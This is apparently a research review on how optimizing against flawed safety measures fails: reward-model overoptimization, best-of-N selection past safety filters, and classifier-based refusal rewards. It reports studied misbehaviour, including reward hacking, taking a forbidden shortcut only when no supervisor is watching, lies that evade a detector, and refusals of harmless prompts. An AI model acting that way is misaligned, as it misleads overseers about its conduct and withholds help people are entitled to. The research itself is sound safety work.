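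On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a practical version of testing and trying again, in which developers audit a model in several ways during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. Each attempt uses what the last audit found, so the process does optimize somewhat against the audits. MacDermott accepts that this is true of validation in general, but says that in practice validation causes much less overfitting than training directly on the measure. Rewinding fine-tuning also requires much less retraining than rewinding pretraining. If a flawed safety signal did harm during pretraining, undoing it could mean training the model again from the beginning.

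## Experiments that vary the amount of optimization

To find where overoptimization begins, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's outputs at many points along a training run. Asking people is expensive because neighbouring points differ only slightly, so each point needs many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced a cheaper method, which treats a large reward model's scores as the true quality. Later teams have borrowed this method.

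### A reward model in the role of the truth

The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one. The team then used these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It trained policies against the proxies and, throughout that training, scored the policies' outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold model was not used in training after it had labelled the pairs, so it could serve as the held-out judge.

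The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant a sets how much each unit of distance is worth at first, and b sets how quickly the returns worsen. Best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, followed a different curve, d(a − bd). The team settled on that second formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tried n = 60,000, and the formula still held. Both curves are descriptions that fit, with no derivation behind them, and the one for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

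With better proxies, the gold score began to fall later. Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a barely changed. More labelled pairs also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same pairs four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many pairs improved it substantially. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as that of a policy with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This is mildly reassuring about stronger policies, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

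A KL penalty made runs stop moving away from the initial policy sooner, but it did not measurably improve their gold scores at any given distance from that policy. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. It also doesn't show that penalties are useless, because an overoptimized policy would have benefited from stopping earlier.

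The gold model, which labels the proxy's training data, is itself a reward model and can be wrong about what people want. The experiment captures the proxy's errors in imitating the gold model but can't detect the gold model's own errors. It also measures the general quality of answers, not their safety.

### Four stages with one judge

To illustrate the curve with invented constants, let a = 1 and b = 0.3, with natural logarithms. The true gain is about 2.0 at d = 3, peaks at about 3.1 near d = 10, and falls back to about 2.0 at d = 20 and to about zero at d = 28. A developer who stopped at d = 3 and another who stopped at d = 20 would have about equally good policies, but the second would see a much higher proxy score.

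The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a modest improvement in the judge can move it a long way. Lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 10 to about 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 3.1 to 5.0.

Suppose a developer uses the safety signal in four stages, each of which moves the policy by d = 5. The policy's final distance from its starting point depends on the directions of the moves. If we picture the policy as a bell-shaped cloud of fixed width, and each stage as a shift of its centre, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the shift's length and d is proportional to the length itself. Four shifts in the same direction therefore give a total of d = 20, while four shifts at right angles to one another give d = √(4 × 5²) = 10, by Pythagoras' theorem.

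| Stages completed | True gain, one judge, same direction | True gain, one judge, unrelated directions | True gain, new judge at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 10.3 |

With one judge and a single direction, the last two of the four stages do harm, whereas with unrelated directions the four stages end close to the peak. The calculation assumes Gaussian shifts, which a language model's outputs may not resemble, and it applies a curve fitted to single runs to several stages. Some changes to a policy also add KL divergence without affecting either score, so moving in a new direction doesn't guarantee a gain.

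There is some evidence on which case is more realistic. In runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, as it would along a straight line. Several rounds of reinforcement learning with one judge and similar prompts would probably behave like one long run. Stages that teach different things, such as rewriting pretraining text and later rewarding an agent's caution, are less likely to move the model in the same direction. The critics' claim that every further stage prolongs the same search depends on the first column of gains, and they would have to show that it applies.

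The last column comes from a formula that Gao and colleagues derived for training with fresh reward models. If a developer splits a run of total distance d into k rounds and trains a new proxy for each, the gold score rises by b × d × log k. Here that adds 8.3 points to the original 2.0. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It cannot hold for every k, because the score would then rise without limit as the developer added rounds. The team left the prediction for others to test.

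### Renewing the judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested it on small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxies had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled them, and the team trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

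After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, or d = 14. After four rounds in which the policy restarted each time from the original fine-tuned model, the gold score stayed positive at such distances. Pooling the labelled pairs from all rounds worked best, and using only the newest pairs worked less well. Renewal therefore helped, but its gains levelled off after about three rounds instead of continuing at the steady rate in the table's last column, and some overoptimization remained under every design tested.

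The starting point for each round mattered at least as much. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When the team instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though each round used a new reward model. Runs that mixed their labelled data in the same way but restarted from the original model improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to long optimization narrowing the range of answers the policy produced, which left a better reward model with fewer alternatives to reward. Averaging the old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the most badly overoptimized runs.

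This result supports the critics more than any other in this line of work. Developers who train in stages normally continue from the weights they have, and that is the setup that failed here. An early stage that optimizes too far against a poor judge may therefore do damage that a good judge cannot repair later. However, the first round here went well past its peak. Stopping before the peak would have left much less damage to pass on, and the team recommends early stopping when continuing from the previous policy. Both models were tiny by current standards, and every round took place in post-training.

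### Judges that adapt without new labels

Labelling new answers in every round costs money when people do the labelling. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model that adapts at every training step and needs no new labels. To illustrate how a policy can exploit a reward model, the paper describes one that has accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learns to exploit this pattern and continues until training collapses. The paper gives no measurements for this example, but it is a concern for safety training because polite refusals usually begin with an apology.

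Their reward model takes as input both the answer and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing the text. After every policy update, the reward model trains on the answers it scored highest and lowest in each group, as though someone had labelled the pair. Only a small added component and the final scoring layer change, so this requires little extra computation.

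The policies moved further from their starting point than those trained on a frozen reward model, and their answers were better. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-corrected win rate on a standard chat test rose from 28.4% to 34.5% under one training algorithm and from 29.5% to 35.6% under another. The reward model also improved, from 72.3% to about 78% accuracy on preference pairs it had not trained on. In these runs, a fixed limit on KL divergence would have prevented the larger movement that accompanied the better results.

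A reward model trained on its own rankings can reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly ranks an apology first, the preference pair built from that ranking trains it to do so again. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which the reward model trained on its own rankings without seeing the hidden states. It helped a little on chat, but on summarizing forum posts it lowered the policy's win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. The full version reached 81.6%, so the hidden states evidently helped. It is less clear whether they would expose a flaw that the reward model had from the start. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when evaluators and policies adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is a hypothesis, but it points to a real difference between updating a reward model with outside labels,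 as the gold model allowed, and letting it adapt to the policy.

### More samples behind a safety filter

The experiments so far used a single score. Real systems often combine a safety classifier, which rejects some answers, with a second model that ranks the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied what happens to the classifier's mistakes as the number of candidate answers, N, grows. They don't train the policy, so the only optimization is choosing among the N finished answers.

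Suppose that one answer in a hundred is unsafe but passes the filter, and that the ranking model scores such answers above every safe one. With a single draw, the returned answer is unsafe 1% of the time. With 100 draws the figure is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%. The filter's error rate stays the same, but more draws make it more likely that at least one unsafe answer passes, and the ranking model then selects it.

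This can happen even if the ranking model doesn't prefer unsafe answers on average. In a toy example, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe answers that pass have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the ranking model's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe answers and 1.0 on unsafe ones. The share of answers getting through that are unsafe rises from about 2% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. At 8,192 candidates, about 3,200 safe answers pass the filter and the highest score among them is about 1.5, while only about 80 unsafe answers pass but the highest score among them is about 2.6. The same comparison between tails determines when selection on a flawed score stops helping.

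The team then tried real models. They took 714 harmful test prompts, sampled 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and filtered the answers with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench test suite to judge which answers were actually unsafe. One of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork, ranked the answers.

| Ranking model | Unsafe answers among those returned, N = 1 | Unsafe answers among those returned, N = 256 |
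|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

More selection made the system less safe when Beaver ranked the answers and safer when Skywork did, even though the candidates, the filter and the filter's mistakes were the same. An unsafe answer can win in two ways. Sometimes no safe answer passes the filter, which happened in 1.6% of cases at N = 256 with either ranking model. Other times safe answers pass but an unsafe one outscores them, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. A developer could not have predicted the direction of the trend from the filter's error rate alone.

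Wachi and colleagues also tested a milder rule that favours high-ranked answers without always taking the top one. This limits how far the search can concentrate on the filter's mistakes, and with Beaver it kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to that of a random choice among passing answers. With the Skywork ranking model, which happened to favour safe answers, weaker optimization made the system less safe. The milder rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% when the system always took the top one.

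This supports the earlier argument that the conflict between the safety signal and the rest of the objective matters more than how long the signal has been in use. It does not show how large the effect would be in training, where feedback between the policy and the judge would add to it. Wachi and colleagues suspect that searches with such feedback amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not measure this.

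### Observed and hidden reward in small worlds

The experiments above used another model's judgment as the ground truth. Small artificial worlds avoid that problem because the designer can specify the true objective exactly and hide it from the policy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of such worlds from 2017, into text that language models can read. The policy sees a grid of symbols and chooses moves. It trains on the observed reward, while the hidden reward measures whether it did what the designer wanted.

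In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track, and it receives points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also collect points repeatedly by stepping on and off one tile. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and taking it loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present. The designer wants the agent to take the longer route either way.

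The team trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all of them scored badly on both the observed and the hidden reward, and a clear gap of this kind between the two appeared only afterwards. In Boat Race, the 7-billion and 14-billion models earned an observed reward of about 22 by moving back and forth on a tile, and a hidden reward of about 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, two of three runs with the 7-billion model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. With the 14-billion model, the figures were about 40 and 25.

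So the hidden reward also rose in Absent Supervisor at the two larger sizes. The agents learned to reach the goal, which earned reward under both measures, but they took the forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Their hidden reward was lower than their score, but it didn't fall as the score improved. The 14-billion-parameter runs in both environments stopped before they had converged, so nobody knows whether the hidden reward would have kept rising.

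In Boat Race the models found the back-and-forth trick at once, and this timing matters more for the dispute about stages. Training reinforced the trick because it beat the alternatives they were trying. They never sampled a complete lap, so there was nothing better to reward. Giving credit to individual moves instead of whole episodes, keeping a longer record of past moves, and adding a mild bonus for varied output did not help, and a stronger bonus made the text incoherent. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that urged exploration only delayed the shortcut. When a flaw is this easy to find, models can find it even in a brief training run, as the defenders' reply requires. Keeping training short would protect a developer only from flaws that take longer to discover.

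Two other results make such gaps harder to interpret. In an environment where observed and hidden reward were identical, most of the models learned to walk into water, because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. The measure was perfect, and the failure came from poor exploration. In another environment, a much larger Qwen model scored well on a hidden measure of whether it accepted being shut down, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect. A held-out judge can therefore rate a model as safe when it behaved safely only by accident.

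### Distance travelled and time of travel

More optimization against a fixed measure can first help and then harm, but how far a policy moves from its starting point doesn't by itself predict which will happen. Policies moved further with better results when the reward model adapted, and drawing more samples had opposite effects on safety depending on which of two models ranked them. To show that another training stage would be too much optimization, critics need details about the judge and what else the training rewards.

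These experiments are much less informative about timing, because every policy in them could already write fluent answers before the optimization began. None of them compares a safety signal in pretraining with the same signal in post-training. Extending the curve back into pretraining would not settle the question either, because a model in early pretraining moves very far from its starting point just by learning to write. The KL divergence would therefore no longer indicate how strongly the model had been optimized against the safety judge.

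A clean test would optimize two otherwise identical models against the same judge by the same amount, early in training for one and late for the other, and score both with a held-out judge. The comparison of starting points by Wolf and colleagues comes closest, since it shows that an overoptimized policy can harm later rounds. But after an early safety stage, pretraining would continue for a long time on far more text, which might erase both the bad and the good habits left by a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning.

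## Experiments that use a safety classifier as the reward

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) describes models that were overoptimized for safety. After too much reinforcement learning on another model's harmlessness comparisons, some became overly harsh with people who asked about harmful subjects. Others added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. The paper gives examples but no counts, and the models date from 2022, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs now.

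Anthropic's remedies all changed the training signal, not the length of training. It rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and varied the principle from one comparison to the next, using 16 in all. It also used the judging model's probabilities as labels. If the model gave one answer a 70% chance of being the less harmful, the label was 0.7 instead of 1. This worked much better than labels of only 0 or 1.

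The same paper reports an early case of two safety measures moving in opposite directions. Anthropic trained another model on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's score on an automated measure of harmfulness improved throughout training, but in the later stages crowdworkers rated it as less and less harmless compared with other models. Anthropic suspected that the model was becoming evasive. The workers who labelled its training data had picked the more harmless answer, which probably favoured replies like "I can't answer that", while the workers who rated the results had instructions to prefer an answer that explained the harm.

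### A reward that refusals always earn

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives a much clearer measurement. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model directly on the verdicts of a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, which has 4 billion parameters. The classifier labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and also detects refusals. The model they trained, Qwen3-4B, is the same size and can either reason in writing before it answers or answer at once.

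The reward was 1 if the classifier labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise, including when a label was "controversial". The training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of both plain and disguised requests. The team sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since identical rewards give no gradient.

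To avoid grading the policy with the classifier that had trained it, the team used two other judges. One was a general-purpose Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and the other was WildGuard, an open safety classifier that also counted the refusals. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. These are the results when the policy answered without reasoning first:

| Training | Safe, according to the large Qwen model | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
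|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Classifier-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The classifier-only reward made the model almost perfectly safe but almost useless on these prompts. The team did not report refusals of harmful and benign prompts separately, but the overall refusal rate implies a minimum number of benign refusals. Refusing all 2,000 harmful prompts and no others would give a rate of 90.5%. If the 96.6% covers the whole test set, the model must also have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts (64%). With reasoning switched on, the refusal rate was 95.2%, which on the same assumption implies that the model refused at least about half of the benign prompts.

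Scores on standard tests of ability barely changed. Without reasoning, the score on a mathematics competition went from 19.1% to 19.5%, and the win rate on a general chat test fell from 9.5% to 8.5%. A developer who checked only safety and mathematics would have concluded that the training was very successful.

This would have happened even with a perfect classifier, because a refusal is safe. Every training prompt was harmful, so the policy never lost reward by refusing, and nothing in training encouraged it to keep distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. The reward omitted an attribute that mattered, which is the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and here it appeared in a single post-training run.

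### Adding a price for refusal

The hybrid reward starts from a helpfulness score, h, which a separate reward model called WorldPM gives to the answer. The safety classifier then limits how much of that score the policy can earn:

| Qwen3Guard's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| The reasoning or the answer is unsafe | the lower of −10 and h |
| The answer is a refusal | the lower of −5 and h |
| Anything else | h |

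The reward is therefore at most −10 for an unsafe answer, however helpful it is, and at most −5 for a refusal. Because the reward is the lower of the two numbers, an unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of −12 keeps that score, so a bad answer can't gain by being unsafe.

Training depends on how each answer's reward compares with the average for its group. If six answers are unsafe and two are refusals, the average is at best −8.75, so refusals, which score −5, become more likely. Once the policy finds a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 2, a group of that answer and seven refusals averages −4.1, so refusals become less likely. Refusal is thus an intermediate stage between unsafe answers and useful ones. But the formula also penalizes flat refusals of requests that deserve them.

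The hybrid model refused at most 117 of the 2,210 test prompts, so it gave replies other than refusals to at least 94% of the harmful ones. A reply to a dangerous question can be safe without being a refusal, for instance if it explains the danger or offers a legal alternative. But it is much harder to judge whether a reply is safe than whether it is a refusal. The two judges disagreed about whether the hybrid model's replies were safe, though they had agreed almost completely about the model that refused everything.

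WildGuard classified 35.3% of answers as unsafe before training and 1.9% after, a reduction of about 95%. The larger model classified 52.5% as unsafe before and 13.5% after, a reduction of about 74%. Both showed a large improvement, so the hybrid policy had not merely learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard. But they disagreed on at least one answer in nine after training, with WildGuard classifying it as safe and the larger model as unsafe. The larger model may be stricter, as it already was before training. Or the remaining failures may be of a kind that safety classifiers tend to miss, as critics of safety rewards would expect. Nobody checked the disputed answers by hand, so WildGuard's figure of 98.1% safe answers is best read as the optimistic end of a range.

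The judges were also not fully independent of the training signal. The Qwen team had labeled Qwen3Guard's training data with several of its own models, including one of the same family and size as the larger judge.

Later teams have tried to penalize refusals only where refusing is wrong. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), any safe answer to a harmful prompt gets a reward of 1, even a refusal, but an answer to a benign prompt must be safe and must not refuse. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard to judge both safety and refusal. A safe answer to a harmful prompt gets up to 1.5 points, while on a merely sensitive prompt, being safe gets 0.5 and answering the question adds 1. Both designs need someone to sort the training prompts correctly beforehand, so part of the measurement problem shifts from judging answers to classifying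 prompts.

Even a judge built to score responses to both harmful and harmless requests may not remove the trade-off. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with such a judge made Reflection's model refuse 8.3% more harmful requests and comply with 10.5% fewer harmless ones, both in relative terms. A later training stage then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If those changes compound, the model ended up refusing about 3.5% more harmful requests than it did at the start and complying with about 1.6% fewer harmless ones.

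### Answers near a filter's cutoff

In many deployed systems, a safety classifier checks each of the model's answers and replaces it with a refusal if the estimated probability of harm is above a cutoff such as 0.5. Developers may then train the model to have fewer answers blocked. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this pushes answers to just under the cutoff, where small classifier errors let more harmful answers through and block more harmless ones.

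They support this with a theorem about the value of the whole system. It assumes that letting an answer through becomes no more valuable as t rises, that blocking it becomes no less valuable, and that the developer has set the cutoff where the two are equal. The system's value is then lowest for answers at the cutoff. For example, if an answer that gets through is worth 1 − 2t and a blocked one is worth 0, the right cutoff is 0.5. An answer at t = 0.1 is worth 0.8, one at 0.4 is worth 0.2, and one at 0.5 is worth 0.

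The theorem gives a reason to avoid the cutoff, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training leads a policy there. This is plausible with a pass/fail reward, because a policy that is just under the cutoff gains nothing by going further. It is less plausible with a reward of 1 − t, which keeps rising as the answer gets safer. Ball and Haupt argued that answers would cluster near the cutoff, but they didn't measure this, because they never trained a model only to avoid the filter.

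They did test a remedy, Boundary Guidance, which adds an answer's distance from the filter's cutoff to its helpfulness score. The reward is h + |t − 0.5|, where h is the helpfulness score and t is the filter's rating of how dangerous the answer is. An answer at t = 0.45 gets 0.05 for distance, while answers at 0.05 and 0.95 both get 0.45. A flagrantly dangerous answer therefore gets as much for distance as a clearly safe one, on the theory that the filter will catch it. For this reason, they evaluated the model and filter together, and counted every blocked answer as perfectly harmless and completely unhelpful. Their results don't show how safe the models would be without the filter.

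They trained four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter. On jailbreak prompts, the share of answers with t below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80–93% to 97–100%. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, rated harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. The average rating fell for every model, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Helpfulness rose or stayed about the same.

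When Ball and Haupt rewarded only distance from the cutoff, without the helpfulness score, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) came to refuse almost every prompt. A refusal is far from the cutoff, so it earns nearly the maximum reward. The model's harmfulness fell to 0.01, but its helpfulness on benign prompts dropped from 3.14 to 1.24, on a scale where 1 means no value. The three larger models could have earned the reward the same way but kept answering. Ball and Haupt suggest that the smallest model lacked the capacity to earn it in a better way.

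Training with a weak classifier could also make a larger model much less helpful. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its helpfulness when it trained on distance from Llama Guard's cutoff, but lost 0.89 points with a 2-billion-parameter classifier and 0.31 with a 125-million-parameter one. Harmfulness fell sharply in these runs too, so the loss of helpfulness would not have been visible from the safety score alone.

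Two further checks make the gains from Boundary Guidance look smaller. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the helpfulness reward alone, with no safety classifier, also reduced its harmfulness to 0.03. And with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, helpfulness fell in three of the four models trained on distance alone, rather than only in the smallest, as it had with GPT-4.1. Each result comes from a single training run. The choice of judge could explain the small improvements in helpfulness, but the refusal collapse is too large for that.

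### Harm that a classifier passes with confidence

Moving answers away from the cutoff helps only if the classifier is usually right when it is confident. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could increase harm that the classifier confidently mistakes for safe. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured such harm in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Jev is a commercial judge that returns only a probability, and they counted a verdict as confident if Jev assigned at least 93% probability to one side.

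Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%. It never confidently flagged a harmless one. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 missed similar shares, 12.4% and 10.9%, and each also missed about half of Jev's 30. If Llama Guard's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about 3 of them. Grading a policy with a second safety classifier is therefore a weaker check than the classifiers' separate error rates suggest.

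The team then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's estimated probability of harm. On all other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a low reward on those prompts. The team used two classifiers not involved in training to look for harmful responses that Jev had confidently rated safe.

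As measured by Qwen3Guard, the main one, the harm that Jev missed became rarer in all 11 runs that used this graded reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In one Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. The harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so missed harm made up a growing share of what remained. Suppose harmful answers fall from 20 in a hundred to 4, and the missed ones among them fall from 2 to 1. Missed harm has halved, but its share of all harmful answers has risen from 10% to 25%. Critics are right that the remaining failures are increasingly ones the measure can't detect, but this doesn't mean that such failures have become more common.

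The outcome changed when the team turned the same judge's probability into a pass/fail reward with a cutoff at 0.5. Confidently missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard test, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only HarmBench would have approved both models.

Theory gave reason to expect the opposite, since a pass/fail reward soon stops providing a gradient, while a graded one continues to reward differences that may be mostly error. The pass/fail reward did often provide no signal, in 92% of the groups on harmful prompts, against 70% to 75% under the graded reward. But the graded reward also distinguishes between answers that both pass. It gives 0.6 to an answer with a 40% chance of being harmful and 0.95 to one with a 5% chance, while the pass/fail reward gives both full marks.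 Over 300 training steps, this extra information evidently mattered more than the error. Much longer training might reverse the result, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

The pass/fail result also needs some caution, because the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and the second classifier's scores showed no significant change on those. People did not check these runs, but two annotators labelled a sample of answers from late in training in two of the graded-reward runs. They judged only 13.3% of the supposed confident misses harmful. The automated classifiers' estimates of missed harm were too high by a factor of seven to nine. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so people have no settled view on much of this harm either.

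A graded reward from a different judge did not guarantee safety. When the team used WildGuard's probability instead of Jev's, Qwen3Guard found no change in confidently missed harm, but the second classifier found a rise in both runs. In one run, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late answers behind most of that rise unsafe. No person checked these answers either. But if WildGuard and Qwen3Guard tend to miss the same harmful answers, there is more reason to doubt WildGuard's figure of 98.1% for the model that the Qwen team trained on Qwen3Guard.

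Lee and colleagues also tested whether a helpfulness score would protect the model's usefulness. They added it on the prompts that were not harmful. Each pair of figures below comes from two runs with different random seeds:

| Model and reward | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look risky | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
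| Llama, graded safety reward | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness added | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, graded safety reward | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness added | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

On Llama, the helpfulness score improved the answers beyond the original model's and made attacks rarer. On Qwen, it recovered most of the lost quality. It did not reliably prevent over-refusal, which reached 70% in one Qwen run even though the reward penalized refusing harmless prompts. Two runs with identical settings could differ by more than 40 points, so a single run is poor evidence for any of these rewards.

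### Training with a lie detector

In the refusal experiments, the policy could earn a high reward with a safe but useless answer. It is more dangerous when the highest reward goes to bad behaviour that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

They made a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicted the background. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector on a language model's internal activations, then simulated labellers who used the detector to choose between the answers in the rest. The labellers gave 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth, and −1 to a lie that it caught. As a result, they preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. This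 represents people who like a pleasing falsehood unless something alerts them to it.

The detector influenced training only through these labels. For on-policy training, Cundy and Gleave fitted a reward model to the labels and used it to score answers sampled from the policy. For off-policy training, they used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each existing pair without sampling from the policy. They then used GPT-4o to estimate how often the trained policies lied on new examples. Its classifications matched human labels 91% of the time.

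With on-policy training, how often the policies lied depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. When it caught less than about 70%, the policies lied in more than 85% of their answers. One policy trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its answers, while one trained with a detector that caught 95% lied in 8%.

A policy that lied indiscriminately would earn an average of 2 − 3c points, where c is the share of lies caught. That is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies, so a detector that catches 57% should make indiscriminate lying a losing strategy. The policies lied anyway because training had moved them towards lies that this detector missed, and Cundy and Gleave confirmed that it rarely caught these lies.

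A KL penalty could prevent this. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, but deception fell towards zero as the penalty increased. This worked partly because the penalty kept the policy close to a starting model that was already mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the policies were mostly honest and the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could rely on a strong penalty, since training for reasoning models uses ever weaker ones.

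At a given detector accuracy, a reward model that predicted the labellers' points more closely generally led to more deception. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models delayed overoptimization because they matched a trusted standard more closely. Here the labellers' points favoured undetected lies, and a more accurate reward model reproduced that preference more closely, so improving the reward model helps only if the labels are right.

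Off-policy training kept deception under 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. One policy trained this way lied 15% of the time with a detector that caught 82% of lies. The rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the policy seeing only one fixed pair of answers per question, which let it learn that labellers sometimes preferred lies but gave it little chance to discover which lies the detector missed.

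These results come from one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The labellers followed a fixed rule based only on truth and detection, not answer quality. The exact threshold of 70% will probably not apply in other settings. The difference between the two kinds of training is more likely to hold, because it follows from whether the policy can search for the detector's mistakes.

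Detectors that read a model's reasoning have a similar problem, since Baker and colleagues found that penalizing visible reasoning can hide misbehaviour without stopping it. Keeping a second measure out of training gives some protection, but training on the first measure can degrade the second too. Checking the held-out measure against human judgement during training, as well as at the end, would show whether it still works.

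In the dispute over early safety training, the off-policy result favours methods that only filter or rewrite text, because they too prevent the policy from searching for the classifier's mistakes. If pretraining rewards rollouts, the judge's accuracy and the rewards for bad behaviour matter just as they do in post-training.

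## Experiments that apply the safety signal during pretraining

Most experiments with safety in pretraining use a classifier only to change the text the model learns to predict. Tan and colleagues at Meta also reward the model's own continuations. The worry about optimizing against a flawed measure applies mainly to those rewards, but much of the safety gain comes from changing the text.

### Rewriting what a classifier finds

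In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues built the datasets that the Carnegie Mellon timing study later used. They trained a small classifier on 10,000 examples that a GPT-4 model had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored the documents, and they used the higher of the two scores because they preferred flagging harmless text to missing harmful text.

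Documents that scored 0 stayed unchanged. For those that scored 1 to 3, a Llama model wrote new versions that kept the facts and explained the danger, in forms such as podcasts and classroom lectures. These new versions came to about 100 billion tokens. One original was the caption to a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what happened and why it was wrong. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and gets a reasoned refusal. The team then turned such dialogues into short educational articles, which it calls moral education.

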